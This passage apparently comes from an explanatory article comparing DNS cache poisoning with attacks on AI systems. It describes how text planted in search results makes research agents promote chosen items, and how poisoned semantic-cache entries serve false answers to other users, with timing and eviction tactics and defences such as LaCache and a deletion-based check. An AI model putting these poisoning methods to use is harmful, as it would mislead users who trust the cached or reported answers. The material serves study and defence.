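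The researchers tested three open-source agents on topics such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants. To avoid changing real pages, they added false text to intercepted search results. With as few as 13 added words, the agents mentioned the promoted item in 38–51% of the reports for which the search had returned the altered page. When the agents received the whole discussion instead of a short extract, the rate was 30–53%, although the false text made up at most 4% of the discussion.

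The attacker doesn't need to know a user's exact question, because the same few pages appear in searches for many related ones. Pages written by ordinary users made up 17–23% of the addresses the open agents retrieved. Excluding these pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple programs that looked for unusual text didn't reliably find the false additions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that detection is generally difficult because attackers write planted documents to be fluent, relevant and plausible, and a filter that checks only the text relies entirely on content the attacker chose.

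### False entries in a cache of answers

The closest equivalent of DNS cache poisoning is an attack on a *semantic cache*. Companies use these caches to save money by reusing a model's earlier answers. The cache stores each question with its answer, and when a new question arrives, it returns the stored answer if

similarity of the two questions' embeddings ≥ threshold

The threshold is often about 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Different wordings of a question can therefore get the same stored answer, even if they come from different people.

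To poison the cache, the attacker submits a question that closely resembles the target question but contains extra text that leads the model to give a false answer. The cache stores the question and the answer. When another user asks the target question, the cache matches it to the attacker's question and returns the false answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can be worse than a planted document, because the model cannot disregard the false information.

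In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on three cloud providers' semantic caches. It succeeded in 82% of cases on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba, although the researchers had no access to the embedding models. They name DNS cache poisoning as a precedent and blame both problems on a lack of access control and verification.

The attacks are also similar in timing. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and the researchers used the same setting for the other two services. To keep a false answer in the cache permanently, the attacker therefore has to plant it again every ten seconds, or about 8,600 times a day. If another user asks the question first, the cache stores the correct answer and the attacker has to wait for it to expire, as DNS attackers did before Kaminsky. GPTCache, an open-source program, holds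 1,000 entries by default and deletes the oldest when it is full, so the attacker can avoid the wait by submitting enough unrelated questions to push out the correct answer.

However, the attacker doesn't impersonate anyone. The model wrote the false answer, so a signature proving that it did would be valid. A semantic cache also has to accept similar questions, whereas a cryptographic hash check accepts only exact copies. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this inevitably makes false matches easier to create. They found that adding calculated strings of text could make even unrelated questions match, with success rates of about 81% on AWS and 88% on Azure.

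Giving each user a separate cache would stop attackers from reaching other people, but it would also remove most of the savings, since one person rarely asks the same question twice. Another option, described in *LaCache* (2026), is to have the model generate the first few words of a new answer and compare them with the stored answer. This is a little like asking the authoritative name server again, but it uses some of the computation the cache was meant to save. *LaCache* reports that the check reduced successful attacks to nearly zero.

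Zhang, Yao and colleagues got much worse results when they tested LaCache against fluently written attacks, of which it blocked fewer than 40%. A false answer can begin with the same words as the true one, for example if only the web address at the end is different. Their own defence examines the stored question instead. It deletes parts of that question and measures

gain = highest similarity after a deletion − similarity before it

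Suppose the attacker's stored question has a similarity of 0.85 to the one a customer asks, and deleting the extra text raises the similarity to 0.97. The increase suggests that the stored question contains something the customer didn't ask about. Harmless additions, such as a request for a short answer, can also cause an increase, so the program then checks whether the deleted text seems to have influenced the stored answer. If it does, the cache rejects the match and the model generates a new answer.

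When set to reject about 5% of legitimate matches, the program blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of the poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack. It added at most about a tenth of a millisecond to each match, because it prepares the shortened questions in advance. The researchers also tried attacks designed to evade it. Most of those that got through no longer produced the false answer, since text weak enough to escape detection is often too weak to mislead the model. The most successful attack, which assumed the attacker knew the customer's exact question, still worked in 8.7% of cases.
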